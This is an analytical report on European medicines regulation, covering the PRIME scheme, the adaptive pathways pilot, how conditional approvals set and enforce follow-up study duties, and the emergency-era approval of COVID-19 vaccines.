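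The review figures show no obvious leniency toward PRIME medicines. The CHMP gave a positive opinion on 18 of the 19 PRIME medicines it voted on, and on 22 of the 23 in the comparison group. Assessors raised nearly as many major objections to PRIME medicines as to the others. They moved nine of the 16 PRIME medicines off the accelerated timetable, most often because of clinical problems, such as a company seeking approval for a broader group of patients than its trial had studied. Only a fifth of the few assessors surveyed about readiness meetings thought the meetings produced agreement on how much data a company needed and when it should file. The EMA suggests that assessors' worries about premature applications may explain the low share.

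For each of the 21 completed applications, the EMA checked whether the company had followed advice on the main measurement, the comparison group and the statistics. Companies had departed from the advice on 7 of 54 points in the successful applications, and on 3 of 9 in those that ended in refusal or withdrawal. Following good advice may lead to better trials, but assessors may also look more kindly on a company that did as they suggested. Approval rates cannot separate the two explanations. A better test would be whether confirmatory trials support the benefits of PRIME medicines as often as those of other medicines approved early. Cunningham's list of analyses for the EMA's ten-year review, which was under way in mid-2026, does not include that comparison.

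The 2026 reform may force the agency to reconsider who does what. It writes PRIME into EU law, whereas the EMA has so far run the scheme under its general powers. A European Commission presentation published by the EMA describes PRIME as extra support for products likely to address an unmet need and of major interest for public health. The entry test therefore looks much the same. Labmate Online's *EMA welcomes agreement to revise pharmaceutical law in European Union* mentions extended advice given jointly with the bodies that assess value for money. According to Mondaq's *Getting ready for the EU pharma package*, the EMA will also be able to consult other public authorities when preparing advice.

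Pharma Focus Europe's *European Commission and Parliament reach landmark political agreement* reports that the reform includes a clearer separation between giving scientific advice and assessing applications. This is the most important change for the conflict of interest. If the EMA applies it strictly, the rapporteur's team may have to stay out of the advice. That would answer the Ombudsman's concern, but it could also weaken what companies rated as PRIME's main strength, the early appointment of a rapporteur.

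### Adaptive pathways: approval in planned stages

PRIME changes how companies prepare for approval but not the approval itself. Hans-Georg Eichler, then the EMA's senior medical officer, and his colleagues had proposed a more ambitious change in *Adaptive licensing* (2012). They criticised the way regulators treat a medicine as experimental until the day of approval and as fully vetted afterwards, even though knowledge about it grows gradually. They proposed that regulators decide in stages, approving a medicine, collecting more data, reassessing it and adapting the licence. Their later paper, *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (2015), extended the plan to the medicine's whole life, including how health services pay for it and use it.

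The EMA's pilot had three main elements. A company would plan from the outset to widen the group of patients in stages. It would commit to collecting evidence after approval, including real-world data, which come from ordinary care rather than trials. It would also discuss the plan early with patients and with health technology assessment bodies, the national organisations that advise on whether a medicine is worth its price.

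An invented example shows why the order of patients matters. Suppose a heart drug cuts the risk of dying from the disease by a quarter, but each year causes fatal bleeding in 1 in 100 people who take it. Among severely ill patients, 20 in 100 would die within a year without the drug, so it prevents 5 deaths per 100 patients and causes 1. Among mildly ill patients, only 2 in 100 would die, so it prevents half a death per 100 patients and still causes 1. The drug prevents as many deaths as it causes among patients whose risk is 4 in 100.

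A regulator could therefore approve the drug for severely ill patients after a fairly small trial, since the benefit to them is large. The company would then study patients at lower risk, and the regulator would widen the approval as long as the benefits outweighed the harms. (AI developers reason similarly when they release a model in stages.) A conditional approval could serve as the first stage of this process, but its specific obligations are meant to confirm the benefit in patients who already have access, while an adaptive pathways plan also covered the patients who would get access later.

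Real-world data were attractive because they are cheaper than new trials and cover people whom trials often leave out, such as the very old. But doctors choose who gets the drug, and if they give a new medicine mainly to fitter patients, those patients will live longer even if the medicine does nothing. Researchers can adjust only for differences they know about. Such data are therefore better at revealing side effects than at showing whether a drug prolongs life.

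Adaptive pathways involved the assessment bodies early so that a company could learn what they and the regulator each needed before it designed a trial. Those who pay for a drug want to know how much better it is than the treatment they already fund, which a trial designed for the regulator may not show.

### What came of 62 proposals

The pilot began in March 2014. According to the EMA's *Adaptive pathways*, an August 2016 summary of the results, the agency received 62 proposals and selected 18 for detailed in-person meetings. Seven of those, or 11% of all proposals, went on to formal advice, six with the EMA and health technology assessment bodies jointly and one with the EMA alone. The EMA told most of the companies to follow a traditional route.

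*Adaptive pathways*, a notice from the European Society for Medical Oncology, explains why proposals were rejected. Some medicines could not have their use widened in stages, some were for diseases without an unmet need, and others were too far into development for the plan to change. Several accepted proposals also stalled when the companies sought advice on more detailed study plans, because the experts doubted that the studies were feasible or that their methods were sound.

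The pilot was too short to show whether patients benefit from approval in stages, because a medicine takes many years to pass through them. It tested whether companies could write a credible plan, and few could. The EMA deserves credit in some of these cases, because its advisers found the weaknesses before any patient depended on the plan. But earlier access under the scheme relied on evidence collected after approval, and most companies had not worked out how they would collect it.

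### The critics and the EMA's replies

Real-world data drew the sharpest criticism. IQWiG, which assesses the benefits of medicines for Germany's health system, responded to the EMA's final report within a week. Its statement, carried by Medical Xpress (2016), quoted the EMA's verdict that most plans were "vague in terms of the purpose of collection of real world data". The companies had also given too little detail on how such data could clarify a drug's safety, and even less on how the data could confirm that the drug worked. IQWiG concluded that the pilot had confirmed the limits of real-world data. Even if early plans are always vague, the vagueness mattered more for adaptive pathways, which depended much more heavily on later data than an ordinary application does. An ordinary application can succeed with a poor plan for later data because the main evidence already exists.

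Critics also objected to how little the EMA disclosed. Public letters had attacked the scheme earlier in 2016, and in August three groups, including the International Society of Drug Bulletins, called the pilot a failure in a joint statement published by Prescrire. They complained that the final report did not identify the diseases the medicines were for, the kind of trial data the companies proposed to submit, or the patient representatives the agency had consulted. RAPS's *EMA to continue adaptive pathways program as pilot* reports that patients attended only four of the 18 detailed meetings. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep their development plans secret, but because of this secrecy outsiders could not check whether the EMA had chosen suitable medicines.

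Another worry was that nobody could narrow a medicine's use once it had spread. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials quoted the EMA as saying that new evidence could lead it "to extend or restrict" the approved use. The agency has that legal power, but it does not control prescribing, and doctors can give a medicine to patients outside its approved use. In the invented example, treating 1,000 severely ill patients saves 40 lives a year on balance. If doctors also give the drug to 8,000 mildly ill patients, it leads to 40 more deaths a year among them, which cancels the gain. The plan protects patients only if doctors follow its stages when prescribing, and the EMA listed control of prescribing among the issues on which it needed patients' views.

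The broadest objection was that the scheme presented a lower standard of evidence as flexibility. Courtney Davis and colleagues argued in the BMJ, in *Adaptive pathways to drug authorisation* (2016), that the EMA had not made a scientific or ethical case for the approach. The agency replied that it was not creating a new type of approval and would use existing legal tools, so a medicine would still need a positive benefit-risk balance. This is a good answer to the charge of lowering the legal standard, but it is less convincing about what would happen in practice. A scheme that encourages companies to plan from the start for a first approval on limited data could make such approvals more common, even if every decision met the legal test.

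After the pilot, the EMA continued to accept proposals but handled them through its existing joint advice with health technology assessment bodies, and no separate approval route followed. Involving those bodies early was probably the least controversial part of adaptive pathways, but it remained unusual even in PRIME. The bodies took part in six of the 87 pieces of scientific advice that the EMA gave on the 21 PRIME medicines with completed applications.

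Zynteglo, a gene therapy for the inherited blood disease beta-thalassaemia, shows why their involvement matters. The EMA gave advice on it five times and reviewed the application in less than seven months, and the therapy received conditional approval. Its developer, bluebird bio, launched it in Europe in 2020. RAPS reports that bluebird decided the following year to focus on the US market, citing the difficulty of getting the therapy's value recognised in Europe.

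## Writing the follow-up duties

Before the CHMP can recommend a conditional approval, it must agree with the company on which studies will supply the missing evidence, and by when. The agreement usually describes each study in a sentence or two, and regulators later judge the company against that text.

### From an open question to a published duty

Under Article 5 of the European Commission's Regulation 507/2006, a company must complete ongoing studies or carry out new ones to confirm that the benefit-risk balance is positive. The approval must clearly state these "specific obligations" and their time frame, and the European Medicines Agency must publish both. Under the agency's guideline, the company must first explain which questions about safety and efficacy remain open in the proposed use and how each study would resolve them.

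Ojemda, the children's brain tumour drug approved in April 2026, is a simple example. According to the EMA's product information, the main evidence came from a single-arm trial in 76 patients, mostly children, whose tumours had grown despite earlier treatment. Tumours shrank in many patients, but without a comparison group the trial could not show whether they did better than they would have on another treatment. To fill that gap, the company must submit the final results of an ongoing study comparing Ojemda's effectiveness and safety with those of chemotherapy, according to the EMA's public summary.

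The CHMP can also tie a deadline to events in the trial. For Xalkori, a lung cancer drug, the company had to report final survival data within nine months of the 238th death. This ensures that the report covers enough deaths for a useful comparison, but nobody can predict when it will arrive. A calendar date is easier to enforce, though it may fall before there is enough data to answer the question. Under the guideline, the CHMP should move a date only for reasons that nobody could have expected at approval.

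The finished duties go into section E of Annex II to the Commission's decision, under the EMA's standard heading, *Specific obligation to complete post-authorisation measures*. The agency also publishes them in its assessment report, and patients can read in the pack leaflet that the approval is conditional.

### Binding duties and weaker commitments

Companies often take on other tasks after approval, even when the approval is standard. The trade summary *EMA updates Q&A Document on Procedures Issues* lists further conditions in Annex II, safety studies in the risk management plan, and EMA recommendations, which do not bind the company. Only specific obligations keep an approval conditional until the company has fulfilled them, and a company that neglects them risks losing the approval.

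A study can be useful without being a specific obligation. The CHMP moved three studies of Prezista, an HIV drug, from the list of specific obligations to ordinary follow-up. One tested how the drug interacts with an antibiotic, and another would have extended a trial to 96 weeks. The committee did not expect the third to change what earlier trials had found. Doctors could still learn from all three, but the CHMP no longer needed them to confirm the benefit in the approved patients.

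The lists have become shorter over time. Vectibix, a bowel cancer drug, had 16 specific obligations, while every drug conditionally approved between mid-2013 and mid-2016 had one to four. The European Medicines Agency counted 107 obligations in total in its ten-year report, and 77 of them required results from clinical studies. Most of the rest required interim results, extra analyses or practical tasks, such as making sure doctors could get a test needed to use the drug correctly. A short list is probably better, because a company with 16 duties can report steady progress on the easy ones while the important trial stalls.

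### An ongoing trial or a new one?

Of the 77 studies, 48 were already running when the CHMP gave its opinion. Sixteen of those had supplied early results that served as main evidence for the approval.

The main argument for using an ongoing trial is that a new one may never recruit enough patients once the drug is on sale. *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* adds that people take approval as a sign that the drug has proved better than the alternative. Doctors who believe this may feel it is unethical to assign treatment at random. A trial that has finished recruiting avoids most of this difficulty, although its participants may still switch to the new drug.

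However, an ongoing trial is the safer choice only if it addresses the CHMP's open question, and the company designed the trial before the CHMP had identified that question. Intelence, another HIV drug, was tested in its main trials with one particular partner drug, but its approval also covered combinations with others. More data from the main trials could not provide the missing evidence on those combinations, so the company had to run a separate study. That study recruited so slowly that the CHMP eventually accepted an analysis of existing patient records instead.

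### With or without a comparison group

Of the 77 studies, 40 randomly assigned patients to treatments, 28 were single-arm trials, and four had several groups without random assignment. The design of the other five was not fully specified.

A single-arm study can be enough if the open question is how long responses last or how often a side effect occurs. For Erivedge, a skin cancer drug, the CHMP asked for a single-arm study of 800 patients, after an original study of 104. If a side effect affects 1 patient in 200, the chance of at least one case is about 41% in a study of 104 patients and 98% in a study of 800. But a single-arm study of any size cannot show whether patients live longer than they would have on another treatment.

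The 28 single-arm studies look less worrying alongside the rest of the evidence. For 25 of the 30 medicines, at least one study in the original application or among the follow-up duties had a comparison group. Four of the other five medicines were for diseases with no satisfactory approved treatment, and the fifth was a vaccine against pandemic influenza.

Blinding was much rarer. In 56 of the 77 studies, including 31 of the 37 in cancer, doctors and patients knew who was getting which treatment. This is often unavoidable, for instance when one treatment is a tablet and the other an infusion with obvious side effects. The lack of blinding matters little when researchers count deaths, but more when doctors judge scans or patients rate their own symptoms.

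### What to measure, and in whom

Forty of the required studies had a different main endpoint from the trials that supported approval. The new endpoint concerned safety in 14 of them and was overall survival in nine. Another 29 studies used the same endpoint or a closely related one.

All nine survival studies were in cancer, where the EMA imposed 37 studies. None of the cancer drugs had mature survival data when it was approved, yet ten of the 37 studies measured time to progression and eight measured response rates again. (These figures count studies rather than drugs, so a drug with a second response-rate study may also have had one on survival.)

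Survival data can be slow to arrive and hard to interpret, as in the Sutent trial. Measuring the original endpoint again can still be useful if the new study lasts longer, as 50 of the 77 studies clearly did. A patient benefits more when a tumour stays small for two years than when it regrows after four months. But if the CHMP was unsure whether shrinking tumours prolongs life, measuring the response rate again does not resolve that uncertainty.

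The duty or the study plan behind it has to define any endpoint precisely. In Ojemda's trial, independent reviewers using criteria for fast-growing brain tumours found a response in 71% of the patients they could evaluate. With criteria for slow-growing tumours in children, the figure was 52.6%, even though it included minor responses. If the company could choose the criteria after seeing the scans, it could report whichever result looked better.

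The CHMP must also decide whether a follow-up study should enrol the patients the approval covers or a related group. In the first ten years, only three of the 77 studies enrolled clearly different patients. All three were already running and enrolled patients whose cancer had not yet been treated. A 2023 talk by Anabela Marcal of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) included a more recent drug with two obligations, longer follow-up of the original single-arm trial and a randomised phase III trial against standard care as the first treatment. Ojemda's duty appears to follow the same approach. EMA's *New medicine to treat paediatric low-grade glioma* describes the required study as a randomised phase III trial, and according to company text carried by 1stOncology, the drug's phase III trial is in patients who need their first treatment.

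Patients at an earlier stage of the disease cannot yet get the drug under its approved use, so they have more reason to join a trial. A standard treatment is also usually available for comparison. The company benefits too, since a good result may open a larger market. Data from the specific obligations had widened the approved group of patients for four of the first 11 medicines to move to a standard approval.

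Success in newly treated patients is only indirect evidence that the drug works for people already taking it, whose tumours may have become resistant. The CHMP met a similar problem with Vectibix, which it had approved for use on its own. New data made it less certain that trials of Vectibix combined with chemotherapy could support that use, so the committee added a trial of the drug alone. A careful regulator would require both the trial in newly treated patients and longer follow-up of the patients for whom the drug is already approved, as in Marcal's example.

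### Duties for gene therapies in the EU and the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar route called accelerated approval, which also requires follow-up studies. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* (Nakamura, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) compares the duties for 18 gene therapies approved between 2015 and September 2025. Eight had accelerated approval in the US and 11 had conditional approval in the EU, with one product in both groups.

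In the US, six of the eight approvals were based on a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage or the level of a protein. The FDA mostly required follow-up to confirm that patients benefit. In the EU, seven of the 11 were based on outcomes that patients notice, such as how often people with haemophilia bleed. For these, it was usually unclear whether the effect would last, so the EMA asked for longer follow-up, final study results or data from patient registries.

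The mix of products may partly explain why the FDA appears to demand proof while the EMA appears to accept more of the same data. Five of the eight US products were for cancer, compared with four of the 11 European ones, and cancer drugs are usually approved on response rates. The product tables list a randomised study for three products on each side. The EMA required such studies for two myeloma therapies that had been approved on response rates and for a treatment used with stem cell transplants.

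Tecartus, a therapy for mantle cell lymphoma, was the only product with both kinds of approval. Both agencies required longer follow-up of its main trial. The FDA also asked for results in patients who had not yet taken a BTK inhibitor, an established type of drug for this lymphoma, while the EMA asked for registry data from routine care. The FDA's study tests the therapy in a new group of patients, and the EMA's registry data may reveal problems that trials miss, but neither provides a randomised comparison.

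Nakamura and colleagues partly inferred each open question from the duty that followed it, so their study cannot test whether regulators chose the right duties. One reviewer also did all the sorting. The comparison is still useful as a description of what each agency asked for.

### One trial for both decisions

*A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation*, by a group that includes staff of the EMA and the German and Finnish regulators, explains how a company could use one randomised trial for both conditional and full approval, so that it would not have to start a new trial after the drug was on sale. Partway through the trial, researchers analyse an intermediate outcome, which can support conditional approval. The trial then continues to a final outcome, which can support conversion to full approval.

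Statisticians commonly allow a trial a 2.5% chance of finding a benefit that does not exist. Testing two outcomes gives a trial two chances of a false positive, and one way to keep the total within 2.5% is to split the allowance between them. In the paper's example, the original plan for a cancer trial gave 0.2% to complete remission (no detectable cancer) and 2.3% to survival. The trial counted as a success if either outcome passed, so it could succeed on remission alone, even if patients lived no longer.

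The new proposal requires both outcomes to pass. If the drug has no effect on survival, the trial can succeed only if the survival test gives a false positive, which happens at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the remission test shows. The same reasoning applies if the drug has no effect on remission, so each test can use the full 2.5% significance level.

Researchers analyze each outcome twice, so its 2.5% allowance has to cover both analyses. They decide in advance how to split it. Most of it goes to the final analysis, so an early result has to be very strong to pass.

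The example assumes that the drug raises the remission rate from 36% to 55% and median survival from 15 to 22.7 months. Recruitment takes 17 months. The table compares the original plan with two versions of the new one.

| | Either outcome can pass | Both must pass, early look | Both must pass, later look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim analysis | Month 23 | Month 15 | Month 21 |
| Final analysis | Month 28 | Month 28 | Month 28 |
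| Patients | 496 | 478 | 484 |
| Deaths by the final analysis | 254 | 245 | 248 |
| False-positive allowance for remission at the interim | 0.2% | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| Chance that remission passes at the interim | 92% | 57% | 86% |
| Chance that survival passes by the end | 89% | 90% | 90% |

The trial can then go several ways:

- If both outcomes pass at the interim analysis, the company may get a standard approval at once.
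- If only remission passes, and survival shows no sign of harm, the drug may get a conditional approval while the trial continues. A positive survival result at the end can then support conversion.
- If remission misses at the interim, the trial continues, and the drug can still earn a standard approval if both outcomes pass at the end.
- If survival misses at the end, a favourable trend may still be enough for conversion. The paper recommends setting a strict limit in advance on how much harm the data must rule out.

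Requiring both outcomes does not make the trial larger, because survival determines how many patients it needs. Looking at the data early gives the company a longer head start but lowers its chance of passing.

The 2.5% limit applies to the final verdict, so a drug that produces remissions without prolonging life could still receive conditional approval. Such a drug would pass the early remission test 57% or 86% of the time, depending on the plan, if its effect on remission were as large as assumed. The main protection for patients is that the survival result follows soon after conditional approval. A review of average length (347 days) that began in month 15 would end around month 26, shortly before the final analysis.

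The design also has a serious practical weakness. To apply for approval, the company must analyse and report the interim results, and doctors and patients in the trial will hear of them. Some patients may then drop out or switch treatments, and doctors may judge scans differently. The paper therefore recommends that recruitment be nearly complete before the interim analysis and that patients and doctors remain blinded. An independent committee should look at the data first, and the company should see them only if the drug meets the conditions for applying.

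Most of the cancer studies the EMA has imposed were open-label, so they could not have used the main safeguard. For such trials, the authors doubt that the proposal is worth the risk, because the interim analysis would have to come so late that patients would gain little time. The proposal also suits slow diseases poorly, such as one fatty liver disease in which the final outcome may come years after the intermediate one. It works best for blinded trials in diseases that progress fairly quickly, and many conditional approvals do not fit that description.

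### A checkable duty and a vague one

The CHMP wanted Votrient (pazopanib), a kidney cancer drug, compared with Sutent. The middle column below breaks down one of Votrient's specific obligations, as the European Medicines Agency recorded it. The right-hand column is an invented weak version: "Provide further data comparing Votrient with existing treatment when available."

| | Votrient's obligation | Weak version |
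|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Two named trials, analysed together | Any study |
| Comparison | Sutent | Any existing treatment |
| Measurement | Time without progression, as judged by the trial doctors | Not stated |
| Amount of data | 794 cases of progression or death | Not stated |
| Standard to meet | Votrient is not worse than Sutent by more than a margin of 1.22 | None |
| Deadline | A set date, later extended by 457 days | None |

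Under the margin, the trials must show that the risk of progression or death is at most 22% higher on Votrient than on Sutent. If the two drugs are equally good and the groups are the same size, 794 cases of progression or death give about an 80% chance of meeting this standard. With 200 cases, the chance falls to about 29%.

Under the weak version, the company could fulfil its duty by running the smaller trial and reporting that it had found no significant difference. Even if the two drugs looked identical in that trial, the risk on Votrient could still be up to 32% higher, but a reader might take the result as evidence that the drugs are equivalent.

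Votrient's obligation is unusual because it sets a standard for the result. Many others only require the company to submit a study report, so the company can fulfil them even if the trial fails. That is reasonable, since no company can promise a good result, but the CHMP then has to decide what a bad result means for the approval.

Real duties can be vague too. The UK's *Conditions of Authorisation for Vaxzevria* (2023), for AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, includes both a precise duty and a vague one, although the vaccine had full rather than conditional approval. The company had to submit the final report of study D8110C00001 by 31 March 2024 to confirm how well the vaccine worked in elderly people and those with underlying disease. It also had to conduct "suitable clinical studies" by 30 June 2024, with annual updates, to investigate a rare clotting disorder linked to the vaccine. The regulator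 could easily check whether the report had arrived, but the company and the regulator could disagree about which studies were suitable.

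## Approving COVID-19 vaccines in an emergency

The European Commission approved the first COVID-19 vaccine, Comirnaty from BioNTech and Pfizer, on 21 December 2020, 20 days after the companies applied. In the first ten years of conditional approval, reviews took almost a year on average. Comirnaty still went through conditional approval, so it had to meet the usual four conditions, and the companies accepted specific obligations and a yearly renewal.

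### How a rolling review works

A company normally files its whole application at once, after it has its trial results. In a rolling review, it sends the data in batches, and the EMA assesses each batch as it arrives. According to the European Commission's public answers on COVID-19 vaccination, the early batches include manufacturing data and laboratory studies, and efficacy and safety results follow as the large trials produce them. The company can therefore answer questions about its factories while those trials are still running. By the time it formally applies, assessors have checked most of the file.

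Comirnaty's rolling review began on 6 October and the formal application followed on 1 December, according to the European Commission (2020). The main efficacy result came out in mid-November, so assessors spent about six weeks on a vaccine that might still have failed. Some rolling reviews did not end in approval. CureVac withdrew its vaccine from the process. The EMA started reviewing Russia's Sputnik V and a vaccine from the Chinese company Sinovac in spring 2021, but neither was among the eight vaccines the Commission had approved by the end of March 2023.

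The Commission also shortened its own step. It normally takes an average of 67 days to turn a recommendation into a legal decision, including 22 days for consulting member states. For COVID-19 vaccines, it aimed for three days, and it approved Comirnaty on the same day the CHMP recommended it.

Rolling review makes the usual measures of speed misleading because they leave out the work that assessors do before the application. *Comparison between European Medicines Agency and US Food and Drug Administration* (Ghadanian and Schafheutle, 2023) found that, measured this way, COVID-19 medicines took a median of 24 days to get a conditional approval in the EU and 36 days to get an emergency authorisation in the US. RAPS (2020) puts the whole assessment of Comirnaty at 11 weeks, which is still very fast.

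### Why the EU did not use an emergency authorisation

The UK authorised the same vaccine on 2 December and the US on 11 December. Both used emergency powers, which allow temporary use of an unlicensed product. EU law lets each member state do this on its own territory, and Hungary used that power in early 2021 for vaccines from Russia and China. But all 27 countries had agreed to use the conditional route for COVID-19 vaccines. The table compares the two options, mainly as the Commission described them.

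| | EU conditional approval | Emergency authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Licensed medicine | Unlicensed product in temporary use |
| Where it applies | The whole EU | The country that grants it |
| How long it lasts | One year, renewable | While the emergency lasts |
| Data and follow-up | EU-wide requirements and binding duties | Each authority sets its own |
| Liability | Stays with the company | Within the EU, the state must lift it from the company if it recommends the use |
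| First date for Comirnaty | 21 December 2020 | UK 2 December, US 11 December |

With a single approval, smaller countries did not have to assess the vaccine themselves, and every country had the same product information and safety monitoring. The liability advantage was smaller than it appears in the table. Member states agreed in their purchase contracts to compensate the manufacturers for some of the claims they might face, so taxpayers still carried part of the risk.

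The Commission also had an interest in making emergency authorisation look weak. It warned that such a procedure might require less clinical data and weaker controls on manufacturing. That can happen, but the British, American and European regulators all relied on the same large trial of Comirnaty, and their decisions differed more in legal effect than in the evidence used. The FDA had told vaccine makers that it wanted at least two months of follow-up for half the participants.

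Much of the delay arose because the companies applied later to the EMA, not because of the choice of route. They applied to the FDA on 20 November, 11 days before they applied to the EMA, and the reviews took 21 and 20 days respectively. Ghadanian and Schafheutle found more widely that where both agencies approved a product, the FDA did so first but had also received the application first. An earlier approval would have protected relatively few people because doses were so scarce that winter. Had more doses been available, even a short delay could have led to more deaths, since thousands of Europeans were dying of COVID-19 every day.

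A less obvious weakness of the conditional route is that it covers only medicines new to the EU market, whereas the American emergency power also covers new uses of existing drugs. An existing drug found to help COVID-19 patients therefore needed an ordinary change to its EU licence. Ghadanian and Schafheutle report that such changes took the EMA 133 days, compared with 65 days at the FDA, though each agency had handled only two.

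### What the trials had shown, and what was missing

The Comirnaty trial described by the EMA (2020) involved about 44,000 people. Half received the vaccine and half received a placebo (a dummy injection), without knowing which. Among those with no sign of an earlier infection, 8 of 18,198 vaccinated people fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 of 18,325 in the placebo group. The vaccine therefore reduced the risk from 0.88% to 0.04%, or by about 95%. This estimate is somewhat uncertain because only eight vaccinated people fell ill, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 98%.

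The table lists the first four COVID-19 vaccines the EU approved. The conversion dates for Comirnaty and Spikevax come from the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *CHMP Recommends Standard Marketing Authorisation for COVID-19 Vaccines Comirnaty (BioNTech/Pfizer) and Spikevax* (2022).

| | Comirnaty (BioNTech-Pfizer) | Spikevax (Moderna) | Vaxzevria (AstraZeneca) | Jcovden (Janssen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling review began | 6 Oct 2020 | 16 Nov 2020 | 1 Oct 2020 | 1 Dec 2020 |
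| Approved | 21 Dec 2020 | 6 Jan 2021 | 29 Jan 2021 | 11 Mar 2021 |
| People in the trials | 44,000 | 30,000 | 24,000, in four trials | 44,000 |
| Efficacy against symptomatic illness | 95% | 94% | 60% | 67% |
| 95% interval | 90–98% | 89–97% | 46–70% | 59–73% |
| Main specific obligations | Final report of the trial; manufacturing data | Final report of the trial; manufacturing data | Final reports of the four trials and of a larger one; manufacturing data | Final report of the trial; manufacturing data |
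| What became of the approval | Converted 10 Oct 2022 | Converted 3 Oct 2022 | Converted Oct 2022; withdrawn at the company's request, May 2024 | Withdrawn at the company's request, 2024 |

The vaccines cannot be ranked fairly by their efficacy figures because the trials took place in different countries and months, with different variants of the virus circulating. Janssen's vaccine also required only one injection, while the others required two.

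The evidence for the COVID-19 vaccines was far better than that for most conditional approvals. The trials were randomised, enrolled tens of thousands of people and counted cases of the disease rather than relying on a surrogate measure. They could finish quickly because the virus was spreading fast and the vaccines worked within weeks.

When the EMA recommended Comirnaty, it still wanted to know how long protection lasted, how well the vaccine prevented severe illness, and whether it stopped infections without symptoms. It also lacked data on children, pregnant women and people with weak immune systems. Most of Vaxzevria's trial participants were under 55, and too few of the older ones had fallen ill to show how well the vaccine worked at their age. For that reason, Germany's vaccination committee at first advised against using it in people aged 65 and over.

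The other gap was in the manufacturing data, which the rules allow to be incomplete only in emergencies, as Manellari, Musazzi and colleagues note in *Marketing authorisations for unmet medical needs*. The vaccine makers were building up production while the EMA reviewed their data, so the agency had to judge whether doses from the new production lines would match those used in the trials. Documents that hackers stole from the EMA and later leaked show that assessors were worried in November 2020 because early commercial batches of Comirnaty contained less intact RNA, the active ingredient, than the trial batches. The companies answered the assessors' objections well enough for approval, but had to supply further manufacturing data afterwards.

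### What happened to the duties

The companies delivered the manufacturing data, much as the law intended. Each task was specific, and the companies controlled the factories and needed reliable production anyway. The requirement for AstraZeneca to provide data on older people also produced useful evidence. A trial of about 32,000 people, mainly in the US, found an efficacy of roughly 74%, with no sign of weaker protection in those over 65.

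The companies had less success with their duty to follow the main trials for two years. Once vaccination campaigns began, participants who suspected they had received the placebo could leave and get vaccinated elsewhere. Researchers could also hardly justify asking a 75-year-old, for the sake of better data, to go without a vaccine that had just been shown to work. From December 2020 the companies told participants which injection they had received and offered the vaccine to the placebo group. Most of that group accepted within months.

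The trials continued, but without an unvaccinated group for comparison. In the Comirnaty trial, efficacy fell from 96% in the first two months after the second dose to 84% after four months or more. No randomised comparison could show what happened after a year. The company could still meet its duty as written by filing a final report on a "placebo-controlled" trial, even though most of the placebo group had been vaccinated early on.

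Statisticians had proposed a way to save part of the comparison. Everyone would get a second course of injections, with the placebo group getting the vaccine and the vaccinated group getting a placebo, and nobody would know which came first. Researchers could then compare people vaccinated recently with people vaccinated months before to see whether protection faded. But they could no longer compare vaccinated people with people who had never had the vaccine. The plan also meant extra injections for tens of thousands of people, many of whom wanted to know at once whether they were protected.

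Regulators instead used health records from the vaccination campaigns. These covered millions of people, including the groups the trials had left out. As usual with real-world data, though, comparisons could be biased, because people who got vaccinated early may have been older or more cautious than the rest.

In September 2022 the CHMP recommended converting the conditional approvals of Comirnaty and Spikevax to standard ones. According to the explanation published by AIFA, the Italian medicines agency, the specific obligations were "no longer considered key to the benefit-risk" of the vaccines, given all the data from their wide use. The conversion came more than a year before the final trial report for Comirnaty was due, in December 2023. The EMA said the companies' other obligations stayed in place.

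It would have been odd to still call the evidence incomplete at that stage, because the EU had received more than 1.7 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccines by June 2022 and the final trial report could add little about whether vaccination did more good than harm. Still, the committee had accepted evidence from the vaccine's use in place of evidence it had required at approval. That is easier to defend for a vaccine given to hundreds of millions of people than for a cancer drug taken by a few thousand, because rare harms and large benefits are much easier to detect in the larger group.

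The conversion also covered all existing and future versions adapted to new variants. By then the EU was approving adapted vaccines much as it does flu vaccines, requiring less data and accepting some of it later. This is sensible when a virus changes faster than anyone can run a large trial, but it means a standard approval can cover a version that no large trial has tested against illness.

### A harm that the trials could not have found

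In March 2021, doctors in several countries reported an unusual illness in people who had recently received Vaxzevria. The patients had blood clots, often in the veins that drain the brain, and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Roughly one in five of the early cases was fatal. On 7 April, the EMA's safety committee concluded that a link to the vaccine was possible and added the disorder to the product information as a very rare side effect. It estimated that about one in 100,000 vaccinated people had developed the disorder.

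About 12,000 people had received the vaccine in the trials behind its approval. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing even one case among them was about 11%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, which could still be a coincidence, a trial would have to vaccinate about 300,000 people. With a placebo group of the same size, it would need 600,000 participants, nearly 14 times as many as the Comirnaty trial.

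The EMA had already warned, when it recommended Comirnaty, that some side effects might emerge only once millions of people had been vaccinated, and it required the companies to report on safety every month instead of the usual six. The illness was also easier to detect because clots in the brain combined with low platelets are so rare that a handful of cases stood out. If the vaccine had caused the same number of ordinary heart attacks, doctors might never have noticed them among the many that happen anyway.

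The EMA kept the vaccine approved for all adults but added warnings about symptoms, and later ruled out a second dose for anyone who had developed the disorder after the first. National authorities restricted its use further. France limited the vaccine to people aged 55 and over, Germany limited it mostly to those aged 60 and over, and Denmark stopped using it. About two months earlier, Germany had been steering the vaccine away from older people.

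The EMA and the national authorities were answering different questions, though their decisions looked contradictory and probably damaged confidence in Vaxzevria. The EMA asked whether adults were better off with the vaccine than without it. A country with other vaccines on order could ask whether a healthy 30-year-old was better off with Vaxzevria now or with Comirnaty a few weeks later. The answer depended on age, how much virus was circulating and how soon other doses would arrive, so a single approval for the whole EU could not settle it.

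The Commission maintained that the benefits of Vaxzevria and Janssen's vaccine, which carried the same rare risk, outweighed the harm. It also argued that the episode proved that safety monitoring worked. Regulators did act within weeks of the first reports, but by then millions of people had received the vaccine, because monitoring can find a rare harm only after some people have suffered it.

### Pressure and openness

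Critics accused the EMA of both slowness and haste. The agency had planned to decide on Comirnaty on 29 December 2020, but brought the date forward by eight days after Germany and other countries complained, according to Medical Xpress (2020). The EMA defended its pace by saying that conditional approval involved more rigorous checks than the temporary authorisations in the UK and US. That argument was harder to make after the agency had moved its deadline under pressure from governments.

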